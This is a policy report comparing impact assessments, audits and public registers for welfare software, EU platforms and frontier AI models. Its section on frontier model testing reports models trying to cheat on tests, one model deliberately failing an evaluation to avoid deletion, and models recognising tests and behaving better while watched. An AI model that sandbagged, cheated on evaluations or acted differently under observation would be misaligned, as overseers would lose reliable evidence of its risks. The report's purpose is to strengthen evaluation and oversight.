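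Regulators had given the companies little guidance. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published a joint report on the first round. It lists common risks and countermeasures but expressly states that it does not give guidance or judge compliance. *From First to Second Iteration* warns that platforms may conclude from this that small procedural improvements are enough. The Temu decision is more useful as guidance, though companies shouldn't have to rely on fines against competitors to learn what the rules require.

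### What the companies had measured internally

All these reviewers worked from public reports, from which companies can remove confidential passages. They could therefore show that outsiders can't check the companies' claims, but not that the companies had no data. Documents from American lawsuits suggest that at least two of the companies had plenty of data. KGI's *Measuring Risk I* compares these documents with the EU assessments of Meta and TikTok, which present parental controls and screen-time reminders as key protections for minors.

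Hardly anyone used the screen-time and parental-supervision tools that TikTok and Meta offered. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 1.5% of TikTok's users switched on screen-time breaks. By March 2025, 0.15% of minors on Facebook were enrolled in parental supervision. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would ignore an optional reminder to take a break. TikTok's leadership had at first required that new screen-time tools reduce app use by no more than 5%. Neither company disclosed in its EU assessment how many people used the tools.

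Court papers cover only what a particular lawsuit is about, and KGI describes the evidence as still emerging and incomplete. But low uptake is a simple factual claim, and either company could have corrected it by publishing its own figures.

A rule for frontier models should therefore go beyond "appropriate evidence" and require developers to include every measurement they already hold on a listed risk, even those that make the model look worse. For example, if a developer's staff had found that a safeguard failed in one out of five attempts, the developer could not describe the safeguard as robust and leave out that figure.

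### What outside researchers can obtain

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to check a platform's claims for themselves. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect any personal data and study systemic risks as the DSA defines them. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that researchers have been able to ask platforms for publicly visible data, such as posts, since 2023. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data.

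Even public data has been hard to get. X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to the Commission, which fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly for this. X rejected applicants who couldn't prove they would use the data solely to study systemic risks. netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's decision counts a wait of more than two months as undue delay and lets eligible researchers scrape public posts without asking first.

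Researchers can also sue for access to data. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data, without quota limits, ahead of the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) also report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the group had lost an earlier case about the German elections because it waited too long to go to court.

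X has since promised to stop charging eligible researchers for access and to decide on their applications faster. The Board for Digital Services thought the plan was insufficient, but the Commission accepted it in July and gave X six months to carry it out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, cites a tracker of researchers' applications in which no applicant had received direct access from X. Samuel argues that the only way to find out whether that has changed is to keep applying.

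Better access to data won't make up for a poor assessment. Few civil society groups have the staff to analyse a platform's internal data, as ECNL points out, so the company still has to publish evidence for its claims. The law also doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering ready-made statistics, which are of little use for studying what people saw.

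Article 40 now also applies to ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Access to public data will probably yield little, because most chatbot conversations are private. Requesting data through a national regulator looks more promising. For example, a researcher could request figures on how often ChatGPT gave the wrong election date in each language, without reading anyone's conversations. This evidence comes after release, so it can inform the assessment of the next model but not of the one already in use.

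### When consultation changes something

Under the DSA's preamble, platforms should consult experts and affected groups, and they list many meetings. ECNL found that X had dealt mostly with governments and law enforcement, that Facebook named the topics of its consultations but not what participants said, and that TikTok mentioned attending a digital rights conference but not what it learned. None of this shows that a platform changed anything in response. The scoring in Canada's impact assessment gives departments little more reason to listen to the people they consult.

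The Dutch government has tried a more demanding form of discussion. In 2023 Utrecht University and a government IT team guided public bodies through the Netherlands' human rights assessment (IAMA, or FRAIA in English) for 15 algorithms. Most of the bodies were municipalities, but the tax authority and the military police also took part. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard format of five hours, usually spread over two or three days. Sessions had between three and twenty participants, and the paper recommends four to eight. Five hours was ample for many of the algorithms but too short for some, particularly when the team still had choices to make or needed to check the quality of its data.

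Participants liked the assessment, including those who had arrived sceptical. Lawyers, programmers and policy staff who knew little about each other's work learned how their colleagues had made decisions. In some cases the group found ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible for the algorithm, even though no fundamental right was at stake. Straatman and colleagues don't report that anyone withdrew or redesigned an algorithm as a result. However, they mainly collected participants' opinions, and Utrecht's facilitators generally had no access to the completed forms.

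The pilot probably makes the method look better than it is, because all the organisations volunteered, and the organisers struggled to find enough. Nearly all brought an algorithm that they had already built or were already using, when changing it would be expensive. Starting earlier can also be difficult. One outside software developer complained of a catch-22, because at an early stage nobody knows enough to answer the questions properly. Participants also couldn't tell when an answer was good enough, which may help explain the many gaps in six of the ten completed assessments that Blijden and colleagues later examined.

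These sessions were also mostly conversations among officials and their suppliers. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment* (2022) suggests inviting an interest group and a citizen panel, each to one of its four parts, but some organisations asked what a citizen panel would add. The benefit for our welfare agency is fairly clear, because a tenant can explain why someone paid in cash doesn't have the three recent payslips the form requires, while a caseworker may know only the requirement.

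In San José, California, residents took part in an impact assessment of cameras that the city was testing on a municipal vehicle. Software would learn to recognise potholes and illegally dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. The city's privacy office and the research institute Data & Society worked on the assessment with community organisations. Residents feared that the city would use the system to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. According to *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025), the *Guardian* put the pilot on its front page before the assessment was finished. After the public outcry, the city dropped its plan to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

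The newspaper seems to have done more than the assessment to stop the worst part of the plan, as Young and Kneese of Data & Society also say. The residents' contribution was still useful, because the city could replace its plan with something they had asked for. Nobody can tell whether the city would have listened to them without the bad publicity. City staff told the researchers that a public assessment, or one published earlier, could have answered some of the concerns in the article.

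The timing and the stakes explain much of the difference between San José and the platforms. San José was still running a pilot, residents knew what the cameras would look for, and city leaders had a political reason to respond. A platform that collects general views on "women's safety" at a conference gives participants nothing specific to object to. It also helps if someone is accountable for the result. In the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action* (2024), Straatman says that the Dutch assessment often remains a one-off exercise, but that in Rotterdam a named person must sign off on the findings and is accountable for them.

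### Tests of frontier models

Frontier developers can test a model before the public uses it, and a good test is stronger evidence than most AIAs contain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built a simulated company network on which a full attack takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In May 2026 a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the version AISI had tested before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Someone with the same model and network could repeat AISI's measurement, which isn't possible when an official rates an effect as "moderate".

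With only ten attempts, however, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This uncertainty matters most when a developer wants to show that a risk is low. If a model failed all ten times, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 attempts in a row without a success. Even at 1%, an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

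A model's failure on a test may also reflect how much effort the testers put in. For one set of cyber tasks, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), but it has allowed up to 100 million in other experiments. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports AISI's view that the lower limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. A well-funded attacker would use more than 2.5 million tokens, and might also give the model better tools or train it further.

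An assessment should state how many attempts the testers made, how much compute they allowed and which tools they provided. Ideally, it would give results at several levels of compute. If a model succeeds in 0 of 20 attempts with 1 million tokens, 2 of 20 with 10 million and 7 of 20 with 100 million, the developer shouldn't present the last figure as the model's limit, because the success rate was still rising.

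A capability test provides stronger evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a network can clearly do so, unless it cheated, and AISI has caught models trying to cheat. A model that fails may lack the ability, need more help, or have failed on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

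Deliberate failure is part of a wider problem: models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. This especially affects tests of behaviour. For example, a developer might give a model access to a fictional company's files to see whether it steals a password. A model that detects that the company is fictional may behave better than it would in a real one. The benefits software in our example doesn't have this problem, because it can't detect an audit and change its behaviour in response.

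A model can also suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so Anthropic examines the model's internal processing to estimate how often awareness of a test shaped a real choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it found this in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published almost nothing on how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

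XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic already disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests. Reading what a model writes won't settle the question. In AISI's testing, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, IAPS reports. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

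Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings so that they can suppress the signs that it recognises a test and see how its behaviour changes. Suppose a model misuses a password in 1% of ordinary tests and in 6% once testers suppress its awareness of being tested. The developer should base its rating on the 6% unless it can show that the intervention itself disrupted the model. Without such a check, good behaviour in tests that the model recognised is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

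### Consulting about a model with no fixed use

San José's residents could discuss the cameras because they knew roughly where the vehicle would drive and what the software would look for. The developer of a frontier model can't give people such definite information, and it may want to keep an unreleased model secret. The model could also affect almost everyone, and no organisation can speak for a group that large, but the developer can divide the problem into smaller parts.

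For severe risks, consultation should start with people who know how the damage would happen. Hospital IT staff can explain which systems must never go down, and public health laboratory staff know which steps in handling a pathogen stop most amateurs. They can improve the tests of a model, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

The public could comment on this question when the developer writes or revises its frontier AI framework. A developer can publish the framework without revealing an unreleased model, so there is time for a proper debate. Legislatures have a better claim than any panel to settle the question, although a model released worldwide also affects people who can't vote for their members.

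Assessing ordinary harms requires consulting different people. A developer usually has an earlier model in use and can see in broad terms what people do with it. If many of them ask for help with benefit claims, the developer can ask housing advisers and claimants which mistakes harm families most, then test the new model for those mistakes. It should do this in more than a few major languages. According to ECNL, X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages, and platforms hardly discussed Arabic, Turkish or Romani, which many people in the EU also speak.

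A family whose caseworker relies on the model is also affected, but it may never have used the earlier model and won't appear in the developer's data. The welfare agency has to consult that family's representatives, because the agency knows what decision the model will influence. It should then tell the developer about any fault it can't fix itself, such as a tendency to misread handwritten rent receipts.

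Community groups will need money and time to take part in consultations, and a developer that pays them may choose groups likely to agree with it. A regulator could instead collect a fee from developers and distribute it to the groups. The developer should also have to publish whom it consulted, what they objected to, what it changed in response, and why it did not act on any remaining objections.

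## Independent review and audit

Welfare agencies, platforms and frontier developers gather most of the evidence about their own systems, and they all have reasons to interpret it favourably. In Canada, an outside expert reviews a department's assessment before launch, while in the EU, an outside firm audits each very large platform every year. In both cases, the organisation under review chooses its own reviewer. Over three years, the European audits have been mostly disappointing on risk assessment. Proposals for frontier models would fix several causes of these weaknesses, but a company could probably still replace an auditor it didn't like.

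### Canada: an expert the department chooses

The Government of Canada requires its departments to get a peer review for any system at Level II or above. The review needs at least one expert at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV, who write separate reports. A reviewer can be a professor, an official from another institution, a researcher at an advocacy group or labour union, or a commercial consultant, normally with at least five years of relevant experience.

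Suppose our welfare agency hires a university statistician to review its Level III software. The statistician starts by checking the agency's questionnaire answers against its documents. If the agency answered that a wrongful refusal has brief effects, but its case files describe evictions, the statistician should pause the review until the agency resolves the discrepancy, because a wrong answer could put the software in the wrong level. A check like this would probably have caught the confusion in the pay assistant's assessment, where some answers described the prototype and others the finished product.

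The statistician then looks at the data, fairness, privacy, security and staff training. The government suggests allowing one to three months for all this. Reviewers don't have to reproduce the software's results, and they get access to the model only "where possible".

The agency also decides whether the reviewer has a conflict of interest. The government lists payment for the review as a possible conflict and advises departments to pay the reviewer's institution where they can. It warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems, since each would have a reason to be lenient.

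The statistician's report goes to the senior official in charge of the benefits programme, along with the agency's response. The process allows that official to launch the software even if the report lists major problems. The agency must publish the report before launch, or justify publishing a plain-language summary instead. It writes the summary itself, in consultation with the reviewer, and doesn't have to publish its response. The summary could therefore reduce a finding that the software wrongly refuses one family in twelve to a recommendation for "further monitoring". The government could prevent this by requiring agencies to publish the reviewer's list of major problems word for word, except for anything that must stay secret.

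The review's timing is better than its publication rules. The review covers one system and comes before launch, while the agency can still fix the problems the statistician finds. Because departments must publish both the assessment and some form of review, anyone can compare the published assessments with the published reviews to see which departments skipped the review.

### The EU: an audit the platform buys

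Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires each very large platform to hire and pay an outside auditor every year. According to EU Reporter's *Digital economy*, the platform must also follow steps set by the European Commission to check that the auditor is competent and independent. The auditor rates the platform's compliance with every duty in the law as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform must then publish a reply stating what it will do about each recommendation or why it refuses to act on it.

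Some rules make it harder for a platform to buy a favorable audit. FTI Consulting, which audited X in 2024, declared that its fee did not depend on the result and that its team members had done no other work for X in the previous 12 months and would do none in the next 12. These rules address the obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors still have a reason to please the platform, because it will also choose next year's auditor.

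Three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert read all 19 and found that the auditors mostly gave positive opinions on risk assessment and mitigation, with or without comments. They mostly limited themselves to procedure, checking that a platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to some countermeasure, and had paperwork that broadly matched the law. If a platform rated the risk that its feed harms teenagers' sleep as "low", an auditor working this way would look for a written method and a manager's approval, and could give a positive opinion without finding out how many teenagers the feed keeps awake.

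Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* describes the auditors as almost entirely reliant on the companies' own processes. It was also unclear how the auditors had collected their information, or whether any company had resisted.

Auditors disagreed even about fairly simple duties, such as the requirement that platforms let influencers declare that a post is advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors had checked this duty at eight platforms, all of which passed, and found that the auditors understood it differently and tested it with varying rigour.

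Auditors issued disclaimers instead of opinions on the risk assessments of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating the four platforms for possible breaches of their risk-assessment duties. The public therefore got no outside judgment on the platforms that most concerned the Commission.

### X and its two auditors

X was also under investigation, but its auditor, FTI Consulting, still gave an opinion. FTI's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) was the only first-round audit with negative conclusions on risk assessment and mitigation.

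FTI accepted that X had carried out an assessment, though X finished the first one late. But FTI saw no evidence that X had examined its systems in a "robust and effective way". It told X to assess each of its recommender systems, the software that decides which posts people see. X was treating these systems as both a source of risk and a way of controlling it, without clearly separating the two roles.

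The same confusion affected X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X counted this only as a safeguard. Albert explains that FTI expected X to consider the risk of leaving more harmful posts online as well.

FTI also found that X couldn't show that its safeguards worked. X's only measure was how much harmful content users reported after X's systems had missed it. This measure has the same weakness as the welfare agency's count of successful appeals, because it leaves out harmful posts that no one reported.

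X replied a month later in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) and accepted some of FTI's smaller recommendations. For example, it repaired a contact page and promised to record discussions of risk assessments in its board minutes. But it refused to act on the negative findings about risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law's meaning was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X wrote "Not applicable" in the official form's space for any alternative measures it had taken to comply.

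The Commission could have reached a different view of some details. That is a reason to postpone an expensive redesign, but not to refuse the assessment of recommender systems that the law plainly requires. The investigation had been open since December 2023. Two years later, Albert reported that the Commission had just fined X over transparency but still had not decided on these duties.

X then hired a new auditor, BDO. According to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025), BDO audited the period from August 2024 to June 2025 and finished on 1 September 2025. BDO gave no opinion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the main ones on risk assessment and mitigation. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO explained that it had not seen enough of the documents and criteria behind the Commission's case to design proper tests.

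| | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did X assess the listed risks? | Positive with comments | No opinion |
| Did it examine its own design and systems? | Negative | No opinion |
| Did it reduce the risks? | Negative | No opinion |
| Overall opinion | Negative | Negative |

FTI and BDO both gave negative overall opinions, but for different reasons. FTI did so because X had failed individual duties. BDO found no individual failures, and wrote that its overall opinion would have been "positive with comments" if it had been able to judge the ten provisions.

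X rejected its auditor's main criticisms and then hired a firm whose industry group advises members to withhold exactly those opinions. Nobody outside X knows why it changed auditors. Companies are allowed to change, and some other EU audit rules require it to keep auditors from becoming too close to their clients. AliExpress also changed, from KPMG in the first round to FTI by 2026, and FTI was no softer. But a regulator should at least ask X for an explanation before allowing its change.

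DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) uses FTI's work to show that other auditors could have done better. But FTI was less strict about researchers' access to public data. Tech Policy Press points out that FTI relied on X's internal processes to conclude that the company provided proper access, although the Commission had already issued preliminary charges to the contrary. The Commission later fined X partly for blocking that access. FTI would probably have found the problem if it had asked 20 researchers whether X had approved their applications.

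### The later rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of audits, covering 23 platforms and search engines. KPMG also audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work. However, its figures come from published reports that others can check.

Across all duties, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Auditors were less satisfied with the duties on systemic risk:

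| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the listed risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Examine the service's own design and systems | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors thus gave some kind of positive opinion about three-quarters of the time. The two advocacy groups that graded seven of these services on elections and public debate gave no "strong" grades. The results differ partly because the auditors mostly asked whether a process existed, while the advocacy groups asked whether outsiders could tell if it worked.

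KPMG calls the trend a steady improvement, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, a companion article, describes measurable improvements in compliance. Some of this is probably real, since many platforms were setting up their processes in the first year. But KPMG's overall shares add up to 100% without the withheld opinions, so an auditor can improve the figures by withholding an opinion. Suppose a platform has 50 duties and fails 5 of them, or 10%. The next year it changes nothing, but its new auditor withholds judgment on 4 of the 5. The platform now has 1 negative opinion out of 46, or 2%. X's two negative opinions on systemic risk disappeared in this way.

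The overall opinions are even less useful. Nineteen of the 23 services got a negative one, because a single failed duty makes the whole opinion negative. Google (2025) objects that its services complied with 94% of their audited duties and still got the same overall result as a company that ignored the law. This is a fair complaint. A rule for frontier models shouldn't give a late form and a failed biosecurity safeguard the same grade, but it also shouldn't let an auditor offset a dangerous failure with good results elsewhere. Separate opinions on each severe risk would avoid both problems.

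In the third round, which platforms began publishing in late 2026, auditors again withheld many opinions. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that KPMG withheld opinions on TikTok's protection of minors, among other duties, and that Deloitte left out seven potential risks at the online shop Shein. FTI, by contrast, concluded that AliExpress, which had rated the risk of fraud as "very low", had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products worked well enough.

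### Why auditors hold back

The EU's Digital Services Act has no settled benchmarks for how well a platform must assess or reduce a risk. An auditor can easily check whether a platform publishes its terms in every official EU language, but has little to go on when deciding whether its feed is safe enough for teenagers. In practice, the platform fills this gap, and so helps set the standard it is audited against. BDO's audit report on X, for example, lists "developing benchmarks" among X's own responsibilities.

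Better guidance can solve this by giving auditors the same text to start from, though they can still disagree about it. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their own practices with them. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant for the second year in a row.

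The second reason is liability. Albert reports that auditors fear lawsuits or professional sanctions if they clear a platform and the Commission later finds it in breach. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, has therefore advised firms to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating. The official explanation is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the law allows such disclaimers, but the Commission had not settled the matter when Albert wrote.

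FTI's conclusion about researchers shows that the risk of a contradiction is real. But an auditor never sees everything, with or without an investigation. FTI addressed this by stating that its audit did not prejudge any official proceedings. An auditor could also state that its opinion rests on the evidence it had by a certain date. A firm that withholds its opinion protects itself, but it denies the regulator a second view where one would be most useful.

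### Checking a frontier developer

Existing outside checks on frontier developers are narrow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists ordinary security certificates and tests of particular model abilities by specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. It reports little evidence that outsiders check how a developer governs itself or whether it follows its own safety framework.

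The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that one of its sponsors is now rewriting, would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (verifier) to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing whether each new model could help with biological weapons, and to holding back any model that its experts rate "severe". A compliance auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests and acted on the result, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. A verifier would also check whether the tests were hard enough and whether "severe" was a sensible threshold for holding a model back.

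| | DSA audit | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outside body? | The platform | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence |
| Who pays? | The platform | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | Presumably the developer; the government sets conflict-of-interest rules |
| Against what standard? | General legal duties, often with the platform's own benchmarks | The developer's own framework | Methods that the government approves with the licence |
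| Who sees the report first? | The platform | The developer | Developer and government, at the same time |
| Can the company drop a critical one? | Yes | Apparently | Apparently |

The verifier would improve considerably on the DSA's auditor in most of these respects. To get a licence, it would have to show the Commerce Department its benchmarks and methods, and how it would keep them up to date. The department could refuse a licence if any part of the plan was inadequate. Verifiers would therefore have the benchmarks that platform auditors lack, although two verifiers could still use different benchmarks and reach different conclusions about similar models.

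The bill would also give the verifier better access to evidence. FTI noted that X's claims of commercial and legal privilege had reduced the evidence it could collect in some areas. A very large developer would have to give the verifier timely access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. The developer could insist on reasonable security precautions, but the verifier would have to describe any important limits on its access in its report.

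### Who sees the report first

An auditor that reports only to its client may come under pressure to soften its conclusions before anyone else reads them. The verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously. For a report delivered on 1 March, the deadlines would be:

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The report reaches the developer and the department |
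| 15 March | The developer tells the verifier how it will fix any problems |
| 22 March | The verifier gives its opinion on whether those fixes are adequate, if the developer replied on the 15th |
| 31 March | The developer sends the department its response, including that opinion, and publishes a redacted report |

The verifier's second opinion is a particularly good idea. Under the DSA, X could leave the box for alternative measures effectively empty and wait a year for the next auditor. Here, the government would learn within weeks whether the verifier thought the developer's answer was good enough, because the developer has to pass on the verifier's opinion. If the verifier later learned something that undermined a favourable report, it would have seven days to send a new one to both the department and the developer.

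A developer could still ask to see a draft before 1 March. To address this, the bill could require the verifier to keep every draft it shows the developer, along with the developer's comments, for the department to inspect.

### Licences and liability

Under the bill, licensed verifiers could also criticise or clear a developer with little fear of lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, people could sue them only for deliberate misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The obvious drawback is that a verifier who was merely careless would owe the victims nothing.

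The threat of losing its licence would have to keep the verifier careful instead. The department would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, seriously departed from its approved methods or let them become obsolete. It would also have to do so if a model the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to act on. This exception would give the verifier a reason to put its criticism in writing.

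For this to work, the department has to find bad approvals before a disaster exposes them. The bill would let it order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. It should do this for randomly chosen assessments as well as suspicious ones. If a second organisation repeated one in five assessments, for example, a lenient verifier that wrote ten reports would have about an 89% chance of having at least one checked.

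### Choosing and dropping the verifier

King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and expects competition among verifiers to keep standards high. In King's view, developers would avoid a verifier known for slow or incompetent work, and a biased or careless one would risk losing its licence.

Competition among verifiers would probably reward speed and technical skill, but it is less likely to reward strictness. A developer preparing a release will prefer a verifier that finishes in six weeks and asks for small changes to one that takes twelve and might recommend a delay. The market would also be tiny, because only a few companies are large enough to need a verifier. A verifier with two clients could lose half its income by upsetting one of them.

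The bill's section on verifiers does not prevent a developer from replacing a verifier that criticises it, as X replaced FTI. The replacement would do less damage than under the DSA, because the government would already have the critical report and the new verifier would need a licence and approved methods. But replacing one verifier could still make the next more cautious.

A simple rule would close most of this gap. The department could assign each developer a verifier for three years, then assign a different one so that the verifier and developer didn't become too close. It would allow an earlier change only if it approved and published the reasons. It could also collect the fees from developers and pay the verifiers itself.

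The main objection is that there may be too few good verifiers to assign. King hopes the work will attract former engineers from the major AI companies. They know best where to look, but many may own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it, and the bill requires independence from the industry. A regulator could require them to sell the shares and keep them away from their former employer for a few years. Verifiers could also hire specialists for part of the work, which the bill already permits. Each new outside team that sees a developer's secrets adds a security risk, which is another argument for three-year terms over yearly changes.

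Anthropic's draft bill relies on registered evaluators. Whether registration amounts to a demanding licence or little more than a list of names depends on what evaluators must prove to register and who can remove them for poor work. If a developer can choose any registered evaluator and switch to another after a bad report, the register alone won't prevent a repeat of the X case.

### How often to check

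Of these American plans, Illinois's is the only one already in law that requires outside audits, which will be annual and start in 2028. Developers released major models roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so one yearly audit could cover three releases. If an auditor found in December that February's tests had been too weak, the developer might already have replaced the tested model twice. Even the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports would often arrive after a release.

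Some audit findings go out of date faster than others. Gomez and colleagues distinguish tests of the model, checks of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and reviews of how the company makes decisions. Test results for the model go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. The board's power to stop a release changes much less often.

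A sensible schedule would have an outside reviewer check the model's test results before each major release, the surrounding systems every six months, and the company's decision-making once a year. The developer's internal auditors could watch for changes between these reviews, since they work there all year and the company can more easily trust them with secrets. They can't replace the outside reviewer, because they depend on the company for their jobs.

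The outside team could check the model before release by rerunning a random tenth of the developer's tests, along with every test whose result came close to a danger threshold, and reading the full records of the rest. If its results differed from the developer's by more than chance could explain, the team would have to rerun every test.

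## Standard reports and public registers

An outside team can learn a good deal about one model by rerunning its developer's tests, but to compare that model with a rival's or with its predecessor, readers need reports that give the same facts in the same form. Governments have tried to provide such reports for their own systems through public registers, in which every entry has the same fields. Researchers who studied these registers in 2026 found them useful for counting systems but poor for judging them, because few registers record how staff use a system's output or how often that output is wrong. The reports that American frontier AI laws require have a similar gap.

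### What makes reports comparable

Suppose 50 welfare agencies each publish a report on software that helps decide housing benefit claims. To compare the reports, a reader needs:

- fixed fields, so that every agency answers the same questions;
- fixed definitions, because "human oversight: yes" might mean that a caseworker reads every file or that a manager signs a list of 400 refusals on a Friday afternoon;
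- machine-readable files, so that a researcher can sort the answers in a minute instead of copying them out of 50 documents;
- one place of publication, so that people can find the reports and notice which agencies are missing.

Canada's published impact assessments come close to this. Departments choose from the same answers, each worth a set number of points, and publish the results in one register. Comparisons over time are harder because the questionnaire changes, so readers need to check which version each department used. The pay assistant's final score of 46 was 37% of the maximum in the version its department used, but would be 27% of today's maximum of 169.

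The UK's template for describing algorithmic tools, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in 2021 and became mandatory for all central government departments in 2024 (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, 2026).

The risk reports that platforms publish under the Digital Services Act (DSA) are much harder to compare, partly because the companies use different scales. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a paper from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, found that Snapchat rated the severity of a risk on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale at all. Facebook put the risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before its safeguards and tier 2 after them, while Pinterest rated illegal content as a whole "medium" before and "low" after, so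 readers can't tell from these ratings which service has more risk left.

The reports are also published late. The public could not read the first assessments until more than a year after the duty began. Article 42 of the DSA gives a platform up to three months after it receives its audit report to publish the assessment, and by then the platform may have changed the feed that the assessment describes.

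### What Canada's register leaves out

Das and colleagues read all 409 entries in Canada's AI register. They counted the answers in the fixed fields, then coded the written descriptions for information about the algorithm, the office procedures around it and the judgement of the staff who use it.

The fixed fields made some useful facts easy to count. For example, 86% of the systems were meant for internal use. The entries came from 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations. Departments had built 43% of the systems in-house and obtained 38% from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. About 21% of the systems used personal information, and 24% of the entries didn't specify their data practices.

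The written descriptions revealed much less about how people work with the systems. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search ranks possible matches and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. But its entry doesn't explain whether an officer has to stop a flagged traveller or may treat the flag as one hint among several. Many other entries described the time a tool would save without mentioning that it could make mistakes, and few described how staff learn to spot mistakes.

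These findings describe what departments wrote, so a department may train its staff well and not mention it. The coding also required judgement, and the researchers did not calculate how often coders agreed. The counts from the fixed fields are firmer evidence than the conclusions about what the descriptions omit.

Part of the problem is the form. The fields that Das and colleagues list cover a system's name, purpose, users, status, data and developer, but not its error rate, staff training or appeals. They also noticed that few entries came with a completed impact assessment. Requiring each entry to link to the assessment, or to a short explanation of why the system didn't need one, would supply many of the missing details without making officials write anything twice.

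### What other registers ask

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) shows the same problem in many countries. Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and matched the questions in 16 registers and inventories to a common list of 23 fields.

| Field | Registers that have it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Name of the system and responsible organisation | 16 |
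| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description; stage of development or use | 14 |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
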